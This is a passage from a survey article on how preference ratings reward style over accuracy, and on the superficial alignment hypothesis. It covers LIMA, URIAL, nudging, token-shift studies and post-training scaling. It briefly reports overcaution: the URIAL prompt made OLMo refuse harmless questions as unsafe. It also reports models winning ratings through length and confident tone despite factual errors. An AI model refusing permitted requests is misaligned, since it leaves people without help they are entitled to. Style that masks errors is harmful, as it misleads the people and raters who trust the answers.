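Here *a* is the teacher's accuracy, *b* is the student's, and *c* is the share of questions the rater can check. With 255 prompts, chance alone can easily move the result by 3 points, so a researcher who measured 53% couldn't distinguish it from a draw. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence would take over a thousand prompts.

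If style also sways the rater, the worse model can win. Suppose the rater can check the answers in 20% of comparisons and picks the teacher in 65% of those. In the other 80%, the rater picks the student 60% of the time because its answers are longer. The teacher then wins 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 40% = 45% of all comparisons.

### Measuring what raters miss

A fifth is a realistic figure for crowd workers. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the tone. Crowd workers then marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully marked a subset themselves.

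| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In answers written with no instruction about tone, the workers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. They reported them less than a tenth as often in authoritative answers and more than half as often in cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing and admit that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased, but the differences are large. The Berkeley student models copied authoritative tone faster than any other feature, so imitation gave them the tone that best hides errors from raters.

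In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 of the 80 questions from the Vicuna evaluation in about 50 or 100 words. They asked for factual mistakes in some answers and bad spelling or grammar in others. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with at least a master's degree, and two language models. Wu and Aji converted the judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a larger gap between two ratings means a more one-sided contest.

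| Judge | Long, several major factual errors | Short, correct | Implied preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 1025 | 970 | 42% |
| Graduates | 892 | 1029 | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 861 | 1096 | 79% |

The crowd workers rated long answers full of major errors above short correct ones. The website made them wait 20 seconds before voting, so they had time to read the answers. GPT-4 did much better on major errors, but it still rated long answers with several minor errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096), sometimes even after identifying the errors.

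Wu and Aji found that scoring accuracy and style separately helped GPT-4 but not the crowd workers. For *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked language-model judges for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, conciseness, safety and style, plus an overall verdict. Across the models they compared, the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score. The overall score therefore added little to the style score, but style may not have caused the overall verdict, since a judge that favors an answer overall may score everything about it highly.

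### Correcting for length and formatting

Length is the easiest part of style to measure, so evaluators started there. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single sentence in the prompt could change a model's win rate substantially. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, scored 50% by definition, but its win rate fell to 22.9% when prompted to be concise and rose to 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

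Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

```
P(model wins) = logistic(model + length difference + instruction)
```

The logistic function turns the sum of three terms into a probability. The first term represents the model's general strength, the second how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and the third how the two models differ on that particular instruction. Setting the length term to zero after fitting and recalculating the win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback dropped the most places in the ranking, as one would expect if their developers had been benefiting from the length bias.

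The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The correction therefore made AlpacaEval better at predicting people's votes, but people may not vote for the more accurate answer.

A few months later, the Arena's operators applied a similar correction to the votes. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the ranking gives each model a strength score, and the difference between two models' scores predicts which will win. The new version also bases the prediction on differences in the responses' length and number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The largest formatting coefficient was 0.031, for lists. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th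 and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this adjustment.

None of these corrections can completely separate style from quality. LMSYS points out that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. In that case, correcting for length removes some real quality along with the bias.

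### Do people and models still reward style?

Style affects how people vote, although each feature has a fairly small effect. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After controlling for the models, length and other features, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. Length added 8% to the odds and a more varied vocabulary 17%. Correcting for all of these effects together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

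Bold text mattered much less when the user had exchanged several messages before voting, adding 3% to the odds instead of 16%. Perhaps people who read more rely less on formatting, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

More worryingly, users reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web, and checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in a sample of about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.273 and supporting ones 0.285. Most users presumably didn't open the links. Users also preferred longer answers, but less strongly for simple factual questions (a coefficient of 0.156, against 0.334 overall). Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise treated dense text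 and many references as signs of quality, even when the references had doubtful credibility.

Evidence on language models as judges is more mixed. In some tests, their old preference for length seems to have weakened or even reversed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded one of two answers and asked judges from 2024 and 2026 to choose. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answer. All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized padding, so padding the better answer could make it lose, even though they were instructed to ignore length. The order of the answers also hardly affected the newer judges' verdicts, but an emotional tone or an invented citation changed them as much as it had changed the older judges' verdicts.

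Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict (at most 0.011). This is hard to reconcile with *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of those 21 models, strongly preferred answers padded to nearly three times their original length. Norman's team used ordinary pairs of MT-Bench answers, which may reveal little about how a judge treats padding. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, though longer summaries may cover more of the article.

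Formatting has a clearer effect. Soumik also gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and two human annotators averaged 57%. The human sample is tiny, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

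Judges have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is *c* in the toy calculation. Norman and colleagues tested them on JudgeBench, which labels the objectively correct answer in each pair, and on MT-Bench, which labels the one people preferred.

| Judge | Agreement with human preferences (MT-Bench) | Agreement with correctness labels (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83% | 67% |
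| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 85% | 96% |

The three judges are nearly tied at matching human preferences. On correctness, GPT-4o scores much closer to chance (about 50%) than to the other two. A judge's high agreement with human raters, the usual reason for trusting it, is therefore weak evidence that it can spot errors.

Crowd workers may now be worse than language models at checking facts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 agreed fairly well with experts on the consistency of summaries, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The crowd workers scored −0.35.

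### When style is part of usefulness

Preference ratings are still useful for requests that have no answer key, such as a cover letter or advice about a difficult colleague, where users care about tone and layout. Untuned LLaMA often failed to follow instructions at all, so a student model that stays on task and organises its answer is more useful even if it knows nothing new. Also, only the person who wrote the prompt knows exactly what they wanted. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of their comparisons, the experts agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement probably reflects different needs rather than mistakes.

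Zilinskas and colleagues found that correcting for style did not bring arena rankings closer to benchmarks with checkable answers, though it should have if style only distracted voters. Across 38 models, the raw votes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with an index of benchmark results. Correcting for formatting lowered it to 0.70, and correcting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. The formatting correction also lowered the correlation on six further benchmarks, although all of these differences could be due to chance. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which had 795 human votes on ten models, the correlation between ratings and benchmark progress was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

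One likely reason raters missed the errors is that developers who build more capable models also tend to train them to present answers well, so good presentation is a fair sign of a good model. An imitation model can learn ChatGPT's layout and confident tone from a few hundred dollars' worth of training, but it gains little of the knowledge that usually comes with them, so a rater who relies on style will overrate imitation models in particular.

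## What a base model can do with 1,000 examples or a prompt alone

If imitation mostly transfers style, a developer may not need a teacher model. Training a base model on a thousand well-chosen answers written by people might work as well, and so might a prompt with just three examples. Researchers tried both in 2023, and their results became the main evidence for the claim that a language model's abilities come mostly from pretraining.

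### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in May 2023, the same month as the Berkeley study. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (training a base model to act as a helpful assistant) teaches it which format to use with users, out of the many it already knows.

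A base model is trained on recipes, forum jokes, exam papers and lists of questions, so it could continue "How do I poach an egg?" with an explanation, a joke or another question. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, alignment makes the helpful explanation the default but adds almost no knowledge of how to poach an egg.

Zhou and colleagues infer that if alignment only selects a format, a fairly small set of examples should be enough, which they could test. The reverse inference is weaker, because a small dataset might earn good ratings even if a larger one would add abilities that the ratings don't pick up. The definition also doesn't specify how much "almost entirely" leaves out, which later researchers tried to measure.

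### LIMA's 1,000 examples

The team collected 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an older collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style. For example, they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any in the first person. The answers they wrote themselves usually acknowledge the question before answering it.

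LIMA is a useful comparison for the imitation studies because none of its fine-tuning text came from a chatbot. It shows how well a model can do in ratings without imitating another model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples and compared the result with five other models on 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw two answers to each prompt and chose the better one or called them equal.

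| LIMA's opponent | LIMA's answer preferred or equal |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

The fifth opponent was LLaMA 65B trained on Alpaca's 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003. The workers tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained from the same base model on 1,000 examples from people. Length may explain part of this preference, since LIMA learned from long answers and raters tend to reward length.

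LIMA tied with or beat GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons, and GPT-4 won the other 57%. Like the ratings of the imitation models, this result is compatible with a large gap in accuracy. The prompts asked for things like advice, travel plans and fiction, and Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark with checkable answers. They also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, calling 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures, but these were quality ratings too. The study therefore shows that 1,000 examples can produce a convincing assistant, but not that LIMA knew nearly as much as GPT-4.

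The test prompts also somewhat resembled the training data. Two groups of researchers wrote the training and test prompts separately, but they admit the groups had a lot of contact. Of the 50 graded answers, 43 were to prompts with a training example in a related format. On 20 prompts without such an example, LIMA did only slightly worse: 45% of its answers were excellent and 20% failed.

A smaller experiment on conversation is better evidence of elicitation. LIMA's 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. The team then added 30 example dialogues and trained the base model again. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are very few to learn conversation from, so LLaMA could probably follow a conversation before this training. However, the test was small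 and again relied on the researchers' own grades.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on datasets that differed in one property at a time. They had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of prompt diversity by comparing a model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with one trained on 2,000 examples from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher, although the two sites differ in more than the variety of their questions.

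In a test of data quality, a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about 0.5 points higher than one trained on unfiltered answers. But the filters removed short answers and first-person answers as well as unpopular ones, so some of the gain may have come from a more assistant-like style.

ChatGPT's grades stayed flat as the number of Stack Exchange training examples increased up to 16-fold. This fits the hypothesis, but the grades may not have reflected what the model learned from the extra data. Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench rating also stayed flat with more data, while its MMLU score rose.

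### Answers without questions, and rules without training

A model may need even less than LIMA's dataset to start following instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the prompts from that dataset and trained Llama-2-7B on the answers alone.

A base model trained on answers alone had a length-corrected win rate of 43.3% on AlpacaEval against the same base model trained on instructions paired with answers. An equally good model would win 50% of the time, and the untuned model won 2.4%.

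Base models seem to have learned which answers fit which questions before any fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama-2-7B gave to two good answers to a question, one of them written for a different question. The untuned model gave the matching answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after normal fine-tuning. But it gave all assistant-style answers too low a probability to write them.

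Some quite unsuitable training data also worked:

| What Llama-2-7B learned from | Win rate against normal fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 2.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| School maths solutions | 23.7% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |
| LIMA's answers without the questions | 43.3% |

When someone asked how the US states got their names, the model trained only on poems answered in ordinary prose, while the chess model mostly produced more chess.

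The three rules changed the base model's word probabilities as it wrote. One made the end of the answer steadily more likely, another penalised words the model had already used, and the third raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. None of them contained any information about the question. Such simple rules were enough to make the model follow basic instructions and answer coherently, but Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample answers they print really good.

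### Counting the tokens that alignment changes

LIMA's evidence is indirect, because it depends on how much raters like the answers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked directly at what alignment changes. They compared aligned models with the base models their developers had started from, one token at a time:

1. Give the aligned model a question and have it write an answer, always choosing its most probable token.
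2. At each position, give the base model the same question and the aligned model's answer up to that point.
3. Rank all possible next tokens by the probability the base model gives them, and find the rank of the token the aligned model chose.
4. Call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or lower.

Across 1,000 questions, the token produced by Llama-2-7B's chat version ranked first in the base model at 77.7% of positions (unshifted) and second or third at 14.5% (marginal). It ranked lower at the remaining 7.8% (shifted). For three pairs of 7B models, the paper gives slightly lower shares of shifted positions, 5% to 7%. One of those pairs was Llama-2 and Vicuna-7B v1.5, which was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, so the result applies directly to imitation.

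The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts were usually unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model, like the aligned one, gave top rank to the tokens for "Chihuahua" and for the dog's weight and length. Shifts became rarer as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

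### Why a few tokens can matter a lot

At a shifted share of 7.8%, a 200-token answer would have about 16 shifted positions and another 29 marginal ones. If the base model also always took its most probable token, it would have chosen a different token at all 45.

More importantly, the base model never had to write the answer on its own, because at every position it was given the aligned model's text so far and had to predict only the next token. Suppose an aligned model answers the bakery question with "Let's start with the total: 17 × 24 = 408". The base model may well rank "408" first, because the multiplication comes just before it. Without that opening, it might have guessed a final number or written another bakery question. The method would count "408" as unshifted even if the base model would rarely have written the multiplication itself.

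The probabilities of individual token choices also multiply. Suppose three of the 16 shifted tokens determine whether an answer is right, and the base model would choose each of them 10% of the time. It would choose all three only once in a thousand attempts, even though it agrees with the aligned model almost everywhere else.

Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point with chess. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very hard. Lin's percentages also lack a baseline. Grammar and repetition make many tokens easy to predict, so even models with quite different abilities would probably agree on most tokens.

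Changing a model's tokens as it writes gives better evidence than counting them afterwards. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model wrote each answer, but a small aligned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top token had a probability below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens, mostly transitions and formatting.

On GSM8K, untuned Llama-2-70B solved 10.0% of the problems without examples, and the 7B chat model solved 25.5%. When the 7B chat model was used to nudge the 70B base model's outputs, the two together solved 46.2%, close to the 70B chat model's 48.5%. The 7B model did far worse alone, so most of this arithmetic ability must have come from the large base model, as the hypothesis predicts. Increasing the size of the base model also helped a lot, while increasing the size of the model used for the nudges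 hardly helped.

A small number of tokens can account for a large gain in measured ability from reinforcement learning on maths problems. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) had a 32B base model write solutions to AIME 2024 problems and replaced tokens where its probabilities differed most from those of the version trained with reinforcement learning. Replacing under 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from about 8% to the trained model's 25%.

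At the positions where the two models clearly differed, over 90% of the trained model's top tokens were among the base model's top three. Under Lin's method, nearly all of these positions would count as unshifted or marginal, even though training had tripled the score. Training can therefore make important changes even when the method counts few shifted tokens.

A token that looks stylistic may affect more than style. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that a 4B base model solved 10.0% of AIME problems at the first attempt, while its trained version solved 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of that gain. Using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain and nearly doubled the length of the solutions. "Alright" has no mathematical content,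 but it apparently leads the model to write a more careful solution.

These results fit the first half of the hypothesis, since the base model still wrote at least 90% of each answer, but they don't support treating the other tokens as merely stylistic. Whether this kind of reasoning is already latent in base models is a larger question. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) suggests that such reasoning may be less superficial than chat style.

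*Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning, which imitators use, changes more token positions than reinforcement learning does. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin's method to both kinds of training and found the same. It also found that much of the shift from supervised fine-tuning concerns what to say and how to present it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried giving base models only the superficial part of alignment. This was enough to make their answers safe and non-toxic, but it left a gap on school maths and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

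### URIAL: an assistant from a prompt

If alignment mostly selects a style, a prompt might be able to do the same. Lin and colleagues tested this on a base model without changing its weights. They put URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, before every question. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant and gives three example questions with answers.

URIAL in effect imitates ChatGPT's style with three examples and no training. The examples were written to resemble the way ChatGPT and GPT-4 answer. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, usually continues with a numbered list and closes with a friendly summary. One example is about renewable energy, one asks for role-play as a detective, and one asks how to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last explains why torture would be wrong and offers constructive advice instead of just refusing.

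To test it, the team collected 800 ordinary questions and 200 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary questions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful requests for safety. The table gives the averages over all six criteria.

| Base model | Untuned, plain prompt | Untuned, URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
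|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the URIAL prompt, the two stronger base models beat their tuned versions. Vicuna-7B scored 4.46, only 0.13 above its base model with the same prompt. Imitation training therefore seems to have improved chat quality little beyond what a prompt could achieve.

However, GPT-4 scored 4.80, only 0.06 above Llama-2 70B with URIAL. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the open models, including those with URIAL, were weaker than OpenAI's at coding, maths and science, but the averages hardly show this because strong models score too close to the maximum for the scale to separate them.

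The factuality scores are also hard to interpret. Llama-2 7B scored 3.14 with a plain prompt, 3.56 with ordinary examples and 4.16 with URIAL, although URIAL's examples contain almost no facts relevant to the test. URIAL's styled prompt may have brought out more of the model's existing knowledge, or GPT-4 may have scored answers higher because they were confident and well organised. Either effect would raise the scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish between them.

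URIAL does less well on benchmarks with checkable answers. Fei and colleagues tested it alongside nudging on 11 of them, covering maths, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge.

| Average over 11 benchmarks | Llama-2 70B | Gemma-2 27B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, instructions only | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Untuned, URIAL | 47.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Untuned, nudged by a small aligned model | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
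| Developer's tuned version | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

URIAL and nudging earned similar chat ratings, differing by at most 0.15 points out of 5, but nudging scored 10 to 25 points higher on the benchmarks. URIAL even lowered OLMo's average, because the prompt caused the model to refuse harmless questions as unsafe.

At least some of the gap between URIAL and the tuned models arose because URIAL was a poor way to elicit these particular skills, not because the base models lacked them. Nudging, which also left the large model's weights unchanged, closed most or all of the gap. URIAL's scores therefore set a lower limit on what the base model can do.

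### How URIAL compares on MT-Bench

Lin's team had tested URIAL on only a few base models, mostly with their own question set. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench to test it on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use for research. They scored the first answer to each question and the answer to its follow-up separately.

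| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
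| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL nearly matched tuning for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama-2 70B, which were also in Lin's original test. It fell well short of tuning for the newer and stronger models. GPT-4 had the largest gap in the table, scoring 6.50 with URIAL and 8.99 for the tuned version.

About four-fifths of GPT-4's gap comes from the second answers. URIAL contains only single exchanges, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is why the models handled follow-up questions badly. Extending its three examples to two exchanges each raised Llama-3.1 8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three new two-exchange examples to the original prompt instead raised the score to 6.71. The tuned version scored 7.73, so the new examples closed a little more than half of the gap. LIMA had a similar weakness, which training on 30 dialogues mostly fixed.

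Llama-3 70B also scored lower with URIAL than the older Llama-2 70B, 6.40 against 7.11. The newer base model is very unlikely to contain less knowledge. One fixed prompt suits some models better than others, so it is an unreliable measure of what a base model can do.

The scores by category show the same problem. For Llama-3.1 8B, tuning added 3.25 points in maths and only 0.80 in the humanities, which would be expected if tuning taught some maths skill and the prompt could supply essay style. For GPT-4 the pattern reversed, and the gap was 0.82 points in maths and 4.02 in the humanities. A model that can do the maths surely knows enough history to answer the humanities questions, so the prompt must not have brought out that knowledge.

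### What the decoding settings contribute

Some of URIAL's success came from how Lin's team generated text rather than from the prompt. URIAL's published code sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to 0, so the model always takes the most probable one. The code also applies a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens the model has already used less likely.

With these settings and no examples, untuned Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench. With URIAL it scored 7.00, and the tuned version scored 8.06. The settings alone produced a reasonable assistant, much like Hewitt's rules, one of which also penalized repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that untuned models did much worse at other settings, while the tuned model did well at nearly all of them. Fine-tuning makes good answers likely enough that a model keeps producing them when it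 samples at random.

Examples make more of a difference in a harder comparison. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Mistral 7B v0.2 won 2.9% of comparisons without examples and 12.5% with three good ones. Ten examples raised this to 14.9%, and adding more didn't help. On MT-Bench, extra examples also stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

Removing the questions from URIAL's examples barely changed Mistral's score, from 6.99 to 6.94. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered it to 5.04, well below the 6.52 it scored with no examples in the same test. Like Hewitt's training on answers alone, this suggests that the base model can already relate answers to questions and mainly needs examples of what an answer should look like. Mismatched pairs give it a wrong pattern to follow.

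Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning with the same data. For Mistral, the two methods gave about equally good first answers with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving with more. Llama-3.1 8B did better with 3 to 30 examples in its prompt than when fine-tuned on the same number, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning was clearly better for follow-up questions in both models, even though its training examples, like those in the prompts, were single exchanges. Fine-tuning therefore does more than store a prompt in the weights, but these scores can't show whether the additional gain comes from better elicitation or new ability.

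### Newer and smaller base models

Later results depend a lot on which tuned model researchers choose for comparison. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) repeated Lin's test with models from Meta's Llama 3 family and the European project EuroLLM. GPT-4 again scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the average scores exclude safety.

| Base model | Untuned, plain prompt | Untuned, URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
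|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL practically matched tuning for EuroLLM 9B but not for either Llama model. Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out that Meta also trained its models on preferences between answers, which the EuroLLM team did not. If that explains the difference, a prompt can replace much of what supervised fine-tuning adds to chat ratings, but less of what the later stages add. An imitator who uses only supervised fine-tuning is in the same position as EuroLLM's developers. But Meta may simply have had better data, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

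The gap between prompting and tuning was wider for small models. Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.5 points higher with tuning than with the URIAL prompt, twice the difference for the 8B model. Either the small model had less ability for a prompt to bring out, or it was worse at following the examples. URIAL also lagged further behind tuning in French and Spanish than in English.

*RIDE* (2025), which chooses and restyles the examples more systematically, got Mistral 7B v0.1 to beat its tuned version on three datasets. That tuned version is fairly easy to beat. Lin's team had already done so with URIAL, and in Zhao's tests the tuned version scored 6.85 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.64 for Mistral's next release.

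Newer base models also make the hypothesis harder to test. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly mix instructions and answers into the pretraining data, so a base model may have seen thousands of assistant-style exchanges before anyone fine-tunes or prompts it. The researchers repeated their main experiments with an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and reached similar conclusions. Outsiders can't check whether most other recent models were trained on such data, so a good score with a prompt alone may partly reflect alignment training that happened during pretraining.

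## Measuring how much post-training adds

Three later papers tried to measure how much post-training adds to a model's knowledge and capability, and they disagree about whether the superficial alignment hypothesis holds. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things: how far scores rise with more examples, how much of the gain a change to the model's last layer can reproduce, and how many bits of information the gain requires.

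### Scores keep rising with more examples

If alignment only selects a format, a model should approach its best score on a task after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on benchmarks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on one kind of task at a time, using 100 to about 10,000 examples. The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), programming, instruction following (IFEval) and questions that take two steps to answer, such as which government post the star of a particular film later held.

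Scores rose roughly as a power law:

```
score = a × D^(1/b)
```

Here *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on maths, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66, so the fitted score is about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. On programming, a tenfold increase multiplies the same model's score by only 1.10, which is much closer to what LIMA would suggest.

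The formula describes only the range they tested. On maths, it would give scores above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples.

The base model also matters a great deal. After training on 1,000 maths examples, Llama-2 7B reaches about 15% on the fitted curves and Llama-2 70B reaches about 61%. This agrees with the Berkeley study's conclusion that a better base model helps more than extra data.

These results are good evidence that a few examples don't bring a model to its best score, but weaker evidence that the extra examples taught it anything new. Raghavendra's team tested the models without worked examples in the prompt and reported no pass@k scores, so the base models may have had more ability than these tests showed. The team allows for both explanations, saying that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively.

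### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the mistakes Llama-3 models made before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. The maths training data used a fixed layout of sub-questions and answers, followed by a marker and the final number. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for errors in layout, reasoning and arithmetic, and could find more than one type.

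Format errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. The 100-example model's answers looked right, so someone glancing at them might think it had learned the task. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes a similar split in a 1-billion-parameter model, which learned the answer format from minimal supervised fine-tuning and then improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

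The 2024 paper also reports that the 8B model's total maths errors correlated more closely with its reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with its format errors (0.93). This adds little to the error counts themselves, which are better evidence. Each correlation uses only four stages of training, and the close match with reasoning errors is nearly automatic, since a model that keeps to the format can hardly get a problem wrong without a faulty step.

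Another comparison held the amount of data constant. One copy of Llama-3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples, and another trained on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K, comparisons won | 84.4% | 0.24% |
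| Two-step questions, accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Two-step questions, comparisons won | 20% | 57% |

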